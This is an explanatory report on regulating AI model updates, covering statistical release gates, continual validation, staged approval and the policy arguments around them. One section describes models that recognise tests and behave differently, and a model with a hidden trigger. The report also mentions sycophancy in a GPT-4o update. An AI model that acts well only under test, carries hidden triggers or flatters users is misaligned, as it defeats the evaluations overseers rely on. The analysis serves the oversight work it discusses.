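The obvious rule for an update is to release it unless a test shows harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show why this works badly. Let *D* be the measured change in score from the old version to the new one, σ the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in *D*), and ε the largest loss the regulator will tolerate. With a 5% error rate, there are two possible rules:

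- Release if no harm is detected: *D* + 1.645σ ≥ −ε
- Release if safety is shown: *D* − 1.645σ ≥ −ε

Suppose an update really loses 20 points, the regulator tolerates a loss of 5, and the standard error is 10. Under the first rule, the company can release the update if its measured change is better than −21.45 points, which happens 56% of the time. Under the second rule, the measured change must be at least +11.45 points, which happens 0.08% of the time. Under the first rule, the company also has an incentive to test less, because cutting the test to a quarter of its size doubles the standard error and raises the chance of releasing the harmful update to 81%.

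The problem gets worse when a regulator checks many categories, such as languages or groups of patients. In a simulation with 32 categories and 512 examples of each, Zhang and colleagues made an update perform slightly worse in one category than the tolerance allowed. A rule that blocked an update only if tests detected harm, with the usual correction for testing many categories, released it 99.7% of the time. A rule that required proof of safety in every category released it 2.6% of the time.

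Proving that an update is safe takes many test examples. When the researchers tried their method on a small program that reads handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test examples of each digit and a tolerance of 3 points, it rejected every update, including updates from a round of retraining that had improved average accuracy. Their formula is deliberately cautious, and it requires about 30,000 examples of each digit to give an update exactly as good as the old version an 80% chance of passing. Better statistical methods would reduce that number, but a regulator that wanted tight tolerances in dozens of categories would still need very large tests.

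A developer can save much of that effort by comparing the versions directly. If two versions give the same answer to a question, neither can be better on it, so only disagreements matter. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a two-stage test based on this. The developer first runs both versions on real requests without checking any answers. If the versions disagree on 0.5% of requests, the new version's accuracy can have fallen by at most 0.5 points. If the tolerance is 1 point, the developer can release the new version once enough requests have confirmed the low disagreement rate. Otherwise, people check only a sample of the disagreements.

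Across more than 14,000 simulated audits of 785 pairs of models, the method approved 56% of harmless updates without anyone checking an answer. When people had to check answers, they checked a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when checking ordinary samples. The experiments are also relevant to Wren's compression of 23 September. Storing the weights with less precision reduced accuracy by almost nothing, but another way of shrinking a model, which an engineer might have assumed was just as safe, reduced it by a median of 14 points.

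The method works for systems that choose from a fixed set of answers. Balachandran excludes open-ended conversation, where two versions hardly ever produce identical text. The method could therefore help with Wren's biology filter, which either flags a request or does not, but it would not cover the warmer tone. Even for the filter, dangerous requests are so rare that an updated version could miss all of them and still agree with the old one on 99.9% of traffic. The developer would have to test those requests separately.

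### Choosing and judging on separate data

A company usually tries many possible changes and proposes the best one. If it uses the same data to choose the winner and to judge it, the winner's score will be partly luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, describes a procedure, or gate, that separates the two steps. It works as follows:

1. Train the models on one part of the data, and set aside 1,800 other cases with known answers, in three groups of 600.
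2. Pick the best change using two of the groups, and compare it with the current model on the third. Repeat this until each group has served once as the judge.
3. Combine the three comparisons and redraw the cases at random 20,000 times, to see how much the gain varies by chance.
4. Accept the update only if the gain is above half a point in at least 95% of the redraws.
5. After accepting, choose the best change again using all 1,800 cases and release it. Otherwise keep the current model.

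Because of the fifth step, the version that users receive may differ slightly from the ones tested. Sunaryono checked the released versions on data that had played no part in the decisions, and called an accepted update a false improvement if it did no better there than the old model. On 11 new datasets, 19.1% of updates accepted by the usual rule, which takes any gain, were false improvements, compared with 1.1% of those accepted by the gate. But the gate also accepted fewer updates that truly gained more than half a point, about 25 in every 100 decisions compared with about 60 under the usual rule.

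The clinical test used existing records for 12 tasks, including screening mammograms, intensive-care admissions, and heart disease and kidney disease in US health surveys, with 200 trials per task. Sunaryono scored the updates by net benefit, counting one correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. None of the 1,199 updates that the gate accepted was a false improvement, compared with 20% of those that the usual rule accepted. For kidney disease, all 133 updates that the usual rule accepted were false improvements.

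The clinical evidence is weaker than it appears from those numbers. All of the usual rule's mistakes came from two of the six data sources, and when Sunaryono compared results by source, the difference could have been due to chance. An earlier run on the same tasks, using a different score, had failed the study's own criterion. With balanced accuracy as the measure, the usual rule almost never made mistakes and the gate made no difference.

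Whether an update is worth accepting also depends heavily on how it is scored. For every 1,000 patients, the accepted updates correctly flagged about 91 more and wrongly flagged 197 more. If four false alarms count as much as one true case, that is a net gain of about 42 true cases. But a clinic would have to follow up 386 people instead of 98, and a hospital without the staff for that could reasonably reject an update that had passed the gate. BRIDGE has so far covered only models that make predictions from tables of data, and nobody has tested it on a chatbot.

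### Small losses and repeated chances

A gate that works well for one update can still fail over a long series of them, for two reasons. The first is that permitted losses add up, as they would for Fibresolve if each update were compared only with the one before it. With a tolerance of *d*, *n* updates could then lose up to *n* × *d* in total, whereas comparing each update with a fixed reference version limits the total loss to *d*. The table assumes a system that is initially right 90% of the time and a tolerance of one percentage point.

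| Number of updates | Lowest permitted accuracy, each compared with the previous version | Lowest permitted accuracy, each compared with the approved version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89% |
| 6 | 84% | 89% |
| 24 | 66% | 89% |

With a fixed reference, a system that improves to 95% can then fall back to 89% in a single update and still pass, although users will have come to rely on the better version. The regulator could raise the reference whenever the system improves. It could also set a total allowance for losses across updates, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, so that an update that loses half a point leaves less for later ones.

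The second reason is that each test is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a gate lets a harmful update through 5% of the time. The chance that it stops 24 independent harmful updates is 0.95^24, or about 29%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 71%. With 60 such updates, it is about 95%. Most companies do not propose 24 harmful updates in a row, and if only one update in ten were harmful, the chance over 24 updates would be about 11%. But a company that keeps revising and resubmitting a rejected update comes closer to the case where every update is harmful.

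A regulator can keep the total risk fixed by making each test stricter than the last. One way is to give update number *r* an error rate of 6δ/(π²*r*²), where δ is the risk allowed over the system's whole life. The sum of 1/*r*² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6, so the error rates never add up to more than δ, however many updates there are. The table uses δ = 5%. Its last column gives the number of test cases a company would need to pass without a failure to show that the true failure rate is below 1%.

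| Update | Permitted error rate | Test cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | About 350 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | About 490 |
| 10th | 0.03% | About 810 |
| 24th | 0.005% | About 980 |

The 24th update has to meet a standard almost 600 times stricter than the first, but it needs less than three times as many test cases. That increase is modest where test cases are easy to collect. Collecting the extra cases would be much harder for a device like Fibresolve, for which gathering data from 300 patients took years.

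This schedule does not prevent small losses from adding up. Balachandran uses the same kind of schedule to guarantee that, with high probability, the test never approves an update whose loss exceeds the tolerance. But the test could correctly approve 24 updates that each lost 0.9 points under a tolerance of 1 point, so a regulator also needs the fixed reference.

### Continual validation

Sun and colleagues combine both safeguards in a method they call continual validation. In one example, an AI agent decides whether a copy of a drug delivers the same amount of active substance into the body as the original. The serious mistake is declaring two drugs equivalent when they are not, which the agent should do at most 5% of the time.

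For each proposed update, the method freezes the new version, then simulates new studies in which the two drugs are known to differ. It runs the new version and a standard statistical analysis on the same studies, and calculates an upper limit on the new version's error rate in each kind of study, such as those where many volunteers drop out. The new version goes into use only if that limit is at most 4.52% for every kind. The threshold is slightly below 5% because the method allows a 0.5% risk of ever approving a bad version, spread over the updates by the formula above.

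The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 propose ten updates in a row, and repeated this 20 times for each approval method. Without any check, every series put a version with an error rate above 5% into use, and the worst reached 9.8%. When every update had to pass the same fixed tests, four of the 20 series put such a version into use. Continual validation approved no version with an error rate above 4.52%. The agent still improved under continual validation, and the final versions recognised equivalent drugs 82% as often as versions picked with full knowledge of their error rates.

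A fixed set of tests fails because developers learn from it. At the extreme, a new version could copy the right decision for every stored case and be wrong on all others. Sun and colleagues avoid this by simulating new studies after each version is frozen. This approach suits tasks for which a computer can generate unlimited cases with known answers. A regulator of chatbots would have to pay people to write new questions and grade the replies, or keep a large secret stock of questions and retire each one after use.

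### Harms that nobody measured, and models that can recognise a test

The guarantees cover only the scores, categories and kinds of request that somebody chose in advance. Even the strictest of these gates would have had no sycophancy score to check for GPT-4o's April update, given the tests OpenAI had then. More data from those tests would have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. Its testers' remark that the model felt slightly off was better evidence than any of the numbers. A regulator could give such remarks some weight, for example by requiring a company to investigate and reply before release. But testers will also dislike some harmless changes, and a company could not tell in advance what would satisfy them.

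The other gap is that a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that a version cannot tell simulated studies from real ones. That is reasonable for their agent, which follows set procedures on tables of numbers, but less so for a capable chatbot. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought someone was testing it. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 980 clean results do not show how it will behave with the public. Betley and colleagues' model with a hidden trigger is a simple version of this problem, since no number of ordinary questions would have revealed its misalignment.

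Regulators have already dealt with products deliberately designed to behave differently under test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. The cars passed for years before researchers discovered the cheating by measuring their exhaust on the road.

Balachandran proposes running both versions on real requests, which is the nearest equivalent for a chatbot. Real requests give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, and the developer can withhold the new version's replies until people have checked a sample. This still would not show what the model does when it can send a real email, and the people checking the replies would see users' private messages.

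## Arguments for and against staged approval of AI

Approval depends on tests, which can miss harms that nobody thought to measure. Drug regulators also depend on conditions outside the laboratory, which are easy to overlook because they have existed for decades. Carpenter and Ezell described those conditions and asked which of them frontier AI meets.

### What approval regulation needs

A regulator's power to demand tests and its power to refuse permission strengthen each other. A company usually wants to launch on less evidence than the regulator would accept, so the threat of refusal makes it test more than it otherwise would. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, partly because of patents, so even a company with a very profitable drug on sale has to keep the trust of the agency that will judge its next one. This incentive should be at least as strong for an AI company that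 replaces its main model every two months.

| Condition | How medicines meet it | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product with clear boundaries | The law defines the molecule | Other companies can retrain a model or build software around it |
| Known companies | A sponsor signs each application | A few large developers, but many firms that adapt their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Decades of data on common harms, such as liver damage | No settled measures of catastrophic risk |
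| Visible testing | Trials involve registration, hospitals and outside experts | Developers test in private |
| Visible development | Insurers rarely pay for an unlisted drug | Large training runs need huge data centres, but smaller changes don't |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors and insurers help to enforce the rules | Similar professions are only starting to form |

### Where frontier AI fits badly

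The eight September changes to Wren, the invented chatbot, showed that the product is hard to define. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this also makes evidence hard to combine. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of hip implant patients because their implants are alike. If a thousand companies have each adapted the same model, a failure at one is weak evidence about the others.

An AI model that fails its review could still be dangerous in a way that a rejected drug is not, because a thief could steal and use its weights. A regulator worried about theft might therefore have to require approval before a large training run starts, as well as before release.

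Deep uncertainty is a more basic obstacle. The FDA knows to look for liver damage and can estimate how often a drug causes it. For some AI harms, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, people can describe the event but not calculate its odds. There may also be harms that nobody has imagined yet. Carpenter and Ezell compare this situation to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

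Regulators could find some gaps in testing by asking a company's staff what worries them, which could have revealed OpenAI's missing test for flattery. For harms that this would miss, Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the strictest possible rule just because someone can describe a catastrophe. A sensible forecast would include how people would respond to the catastrophe.

AI harms can also spread to people who never used the product. A bad drug mostly hurts the patients who take it, so limiting the number of patients limits the damage. If one person uses a model to launch a cyberattack, the victims may be in another country. Lax rules in one country can therefore endanger people in others, and Carpenter and Ezell think common international standards matter far more for AI than for medicines.

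Companies often build products on another company's model and choose their own filters and monitoring, so a regulator may want to approve those choices too. But these companies often lack the information about the model that they would need for a rigorous test.

Even with good rules, someone has to check that companies follow them. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no AI regulator has a comparable staff. The FDA itself struggles with this after it approves a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 studies they had promised.

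Even so, they do not reject approval regulation. They think the conditions for it may not exist yet, and that lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, could help to create them. Drug law developed in this way. The 1906 US drug law let officials inspect and remove drugs already on sale. Congress added review before sale in 1938, but did not require proof that a drug worked until 1962. Competition between countries did not weaken the rules, since Europe began with looser standards and moved towards the American ones.

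Carpenter and Ezell admit that, under this gradual approach, a regulator that learns from experience may learn too late if the worst harm comes early. Some of the obstacles they describe have shrunk since 2024, because there are only about five frontier companies and the US government easily found two of them in June 2026. Measurement has improved less, since the benchmark that the June order called for covers only hacking.

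### Where to put the gate

Two research institutes studied the FDA for lessons and disagreed about which product a regulator should approve. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts, recommends requiring approval of the model itself just before wide release, because after that a flaw can spread to thousands of products and the developer may be unable to recall the model. High-risk uses would need a second approval.

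The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) found that the FDA's methods work best on a finished product with a specific use. Nobody can list in advance every harm that a general-purpose model might cause, so AI Now looks instead to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. AI Now would still require developers to document their models, because the companies that build on them need the information.

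Suppose a hospital uses Wren to decide which patients to see first. A hospital regulator can test whether the product sends people with chest pain to the front of the queue, but would have no reason to test Wren's knowledge of dangerous biology, which is the same in every product built on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly assigns widely shared risks to the first gate and local ones to the second. AI Now's objection still applies to the first gate, because the regulator would have to know what to test.

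The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes starting with light approval requirements and strong disclosure rules, then setting fixed pass marks once good tests exist. In the meantime, developers could release a model to a small group, such as vetted researchers, as drug companies do in clinical trials. However, people may trust an early approval more than its evidence justifies. AI Now warns similarly about "check-box certification".

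AI Now also argues that a regulator has to ask whether an AI product works. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, measures only risks. The FDA's test for emergency authorisation and the test in the July text of the FRONTIER Act both compare risks with benefits, so a regulator that measured only risks could not apply either. But makers of general-purpose systems rarely make specific claims that anyone could check.

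AI also differs from medicine in that the buyer of a system is often not the person it affects. A patient can usually refuse an experimental drug, but a job applicant may not know that an employer has bought software to score her. Limiting a provisional product to willing customers would therefore not protect her.

AI Now found that the FDA has the most power before a product goes on sale and far less afterwards, which is a strong argument for reviewing AI systems before release. A drug is approved once, but if each major version of an AI system needed re-approval, the regulator would regain that power each time.

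### Approving the company, the deployment or the change

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid most arguments about versions by regulating the company rather than each model. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. They argue that thresholds based on training compute are a poor substitute because a small model can be very capable. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many larger models at maths and coding in 2024, yet it was almost certainly trained with far fewer than the 10²⁶ calculations that many bills use as their threshold.

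Supporters of rules for AI companies mainly compare these companies to banks. A drug does not usually become riskier because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. An AI company resembles a bank because it keeps running and changing its systems after release. Rules for the company can also cover dangers that no model test would find, such as an employee sabotaging the safety systems or a spy stealing a valuable training method.

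Under this approach, a developer would regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whatever it called the change. Wren's maker could not avoid this requirement by calling the new model of 30 September an update.

Regular reports would also catch gradual change. But somebody would still have to decide which gains are "substantial", which is very close to deciding which changes are big enough for review. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring abilities remains hard and that their rules would miss dangerous models from companies below the spending threshold. A hospital also could not tell from a company's licence whether this week's version was fit for its patients.

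The opposite approach is to license each use of a system. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) treats permission as a continuing state that a regulator can suspend at any time. Each deployment gets five scores out of 100, for risk, alignment (whether the system behaves as people intend), harm to third parties, human control and record-keeping, and every score must reach a threshold. With a threshold of 70, scores of 92, 88, 85, 60 and 90 would fail because of the 60, although they average 83.

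An approved deployment receives a digital certificate with an expiry date, which a hospital or insurer could check automatically. The regulator could revoke it after a serious incident, if the evidence proved false, if the rules changed, or if the system changed "beyond its approved scope". Anyone could then look up whether a system had permission on a particular day.

Saparning's design has not been tried, and it has gaps. It defines risk as expected harm but approves systems that score high on its risk scale, so the scale must run opposite to the definition. Automatic revocation could itself cause harm, for example if a hospital lost its triage tool in the middle of the night. The wording on scope does not define what triggers re-approval.

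Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, offers a fuller definition, though for AI that US agencies use in their own decisions and not for products that companies sell. An update would need a new procedure only if it was a "material" change, judged by four kinds of effect:

- **Outcomes:** whether approval or denial rates move by more than a limit set in advance.
- **Reasoning:** whether different facts now drive the decisions.
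- **Population:** whether some groups fare worse.
- **Architecture:** whether the agency has replaced the basic design of the system.

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to assess claims, and an update cuts the approval rate from 62% to 57%. If the limit for changes in that rate is three percentage points, the update is material. An update could also be material if the rate stayed at 62% but the system began to rely on medical records instead of work history, because claimants would need different evidence. The office would then have to update its file on the system, give public notice and explain the expected effect. Caputo would not require a full public consultation for every material change, since that could freeze the technology.

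This test is based on what an update does, so it suits changes like Wren's warmer tone better than a list of parts would. The office would have to run the new version on a fixed set of cases before anyone could say whether the rule applies, and it would have to measure the test's limits from a fixed reference version.

### The case against any pre-approval

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, rejects the comparison with medicines and argues that a model is an information product, more like a book than a pill. US law generally punishes fraud or defamation after publication rather than requiring authors to get permission first. Even the narrow rule that former security officials must submit their books for review has led to years of disputes.

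This argument is strong against a regulator that judges what a chatbot tells people about politics. It is weaker when a system can break into computers or send emails, because the regulator would then be judging actions. AI Now treats the constitutional question as open, and suggests that a rule triggered by sale might hold up better in court than one triggered by marketing. Punishing harm afterwards is difficult because it requires proving which system caused the harm, and AI Now notes that large companies can treat fines as a normal cost.

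Castro's second objection is delay, and he cites new aircraft, whose safety reviews take five to nine years. Aircraft are a poor guide to the current AI proposals, since the US ones that name a review period for a model mostly allow 30 to 90 days. His point about uncertainty is stronger, because a company that cannot predict the decision cannot plan its launch.

He also argues that controls on US companies would not stop progress abroad, and that anyone could download a powerful foreign model. This objection is serious for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can switch models, but it matters less for faults in a popular product. For example, the availability of foreign chatbots did not protect users from GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

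Castro would rather strengthen computer security and fund voluntary testing by the government. Better security is compatible with staged release and may depend on it, because defenders who get a model first can repair weaknesses before attackers can use the model. The voluntary part of his plan has gone badly, since the government halted Fable 5 ten days after the president signed the June order.

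The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took that episode as evidence of the effects of discretionary power. It expects any agency that vets models to favour established companies and punish those that politicians dislike. Vinay Prasad's decisions on COVID-19 vaccines show at least that one official can change the evidence a regulator requires, against its reviewers' advice.

Cato nevertheless considers the informal process worse in some ways than a formal one, calling it "a licensing system in disguise". The FDA must tie its decisions to specific risks and give reasons, and a company can appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Cato therefore wants Congress to legislate, but its proposed law would apply only to significant risks and put clear limits on officials, which would rule out much of what supporters of an "FDA for AI" want.

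### An illustration: when restricted release beats waiting

A simple model shows when provisional approval is worth the risk. The numbers are invented.

Suppose testing a product takes *T* months if nobody outside the company uses it, but only *T′* months if a share *f* of users get it early, because real use produces evidence faster. The product would bring benefits worth *b* a month if everyone had it. With probability *p* it is harmful, and would then also cause losses of *L* a month if everyone had it. When testing ends, the regulator learns whether the product is harmful and withdraws it if so.

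During the restricted stage, the expected loss after subtracting benefits is *f* × *T′* × (*pL* − *b*). In return, a safe product reaches everyone *T* − *T′* months sooner, which is worth (1 − *p*) × *b* × (*T* − *T′*) on average. Restricted release is therefore better than waiting when

*f* × *T′* × (*pL* − *b*) < (1 − *p*) × *b* × (*T* − *T′*).

In both cases below, 5% of users get the product early, testing falls from six months to two, the benefit is $10 million a month, and the chance of harm is 10%.

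| | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly loss if harmful (*L*) | $500 million | $10 billion |
| Expected net loss in the restricted stage | 0.05 × 2 × (50 − 10) = $4 million | 0.05 × 2 × (1,000 − 10) = $99 million |
| Value of reaching everyone four months sooner | 0.9 × 10 × 4 = $36 million | $36 million |
| Better choice | Restricted release, by $32 million | Waiting, by $63 million |

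The break-even value of *L* is $3.7 billion. The regulator can also lower *f* from 5% of users to 1%. The net loss in the severe case then falls to about $20 million, and restricted release is again the better option, provided that testing with so few people still takes only two months.

The model no longer holds if the company updates the product before testing ends. At OpenAI's recent pace of releases, a new version would replace the one being tested before a two-month test could finish. If each new version restarted the test, no version would reach the public, and early users would bear an expected net loss of $2 million a month in the moderate case for as long as the updates continued.

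The regulator could instead accept the evidence from the old version for the new one. But the update could itself be harmful, and everyone receives it. In the moderate case, a 2% chance of harm cancels the benefit of early release, since 2% of $500 million is $10 million a month. If the chance is 10% and nobody notices the harm until month six, the expected gain of $36 million becomes a loss of $144 million. In the severe case, a 0.1% chance is enough to cancel the benefit, so the tests for updates would have to be far stricter.

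The model also assumes that the regulator can end the harm by withdrawing the product. Suppose an early user copies the AI system, and a harmful copy causes losses at the full rate for another year. In the moderate case, the expected cost of such a leak is 0.1 × $500 million × 12, or $600 million. A 6% chance of a leak is then enough to make waiting better. If the company publishes the weights, a leak is certain, and the restricted stage no longer limits who can use the system.

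### Incentives that a split creates

A company that sells a product provisionally may not want to finish testing it. If the product passes, the company can sell it to everyone, and if it fails, the company can't sell it at all. Ignoring the cost of the test, finishing is worthwhile only if the chance of passing is greater than *f*, the share of users the company already has. When *f* is 5%, almost any company would want the result. When *f* is 80%, a company with a 60% chance of passing does better by stalling.

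Makena is the extreme case, because its owners could sell the drug to every eligible patient during the second trial. Reducing *f* as the evidence becomes overdue would give a company its own reason to produce the evidence sooner.

The rule for updates affects how companies package their changes. If only large changes need review, a company can avoid review by splitting a large change into several small ones. Measuring the total change since the last reviewed version removes most of that advantage. But if every review takes the same time however many changes it covers, a company can save time by combining many changes in one filing, which makes faults harder to trace.

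Reviews at fixed dates, like the reports that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would remove both incentives, because the date would not depend on how the company divides its changes. A company could still wait to make a risky change until just after a review. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule on major decisions between reports is meant to prevent that, but it depends on the company being honest about which decisions are major.

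Review can also delay safety fixes. A company that finds a dangerous fault may put off the repair if the repaired version has to wait 60 days. It may even stop looking for faults. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules triggered by dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to investigate those properties.

Regulators can solve the simplest cases by letting companies tighten safeguards first and file afterwards, as drug makers can with warning labels. They could also let a company return to its last approved version without a review, but they would have to require companies to keep that version ready, as OpenAI had kept an earlier version of GPT-4o.

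Going back to the approved version does not help if that version has the same fault. The regulator could then issue a temporary permit for the repaired version, which would lapse after perhaps 30 days unless the company filed its test results. Some companies would describe ordinary updates as safety fixes, and the regulator could respond by requiring them to get permission in advance, a sanction FedRAMP uses.
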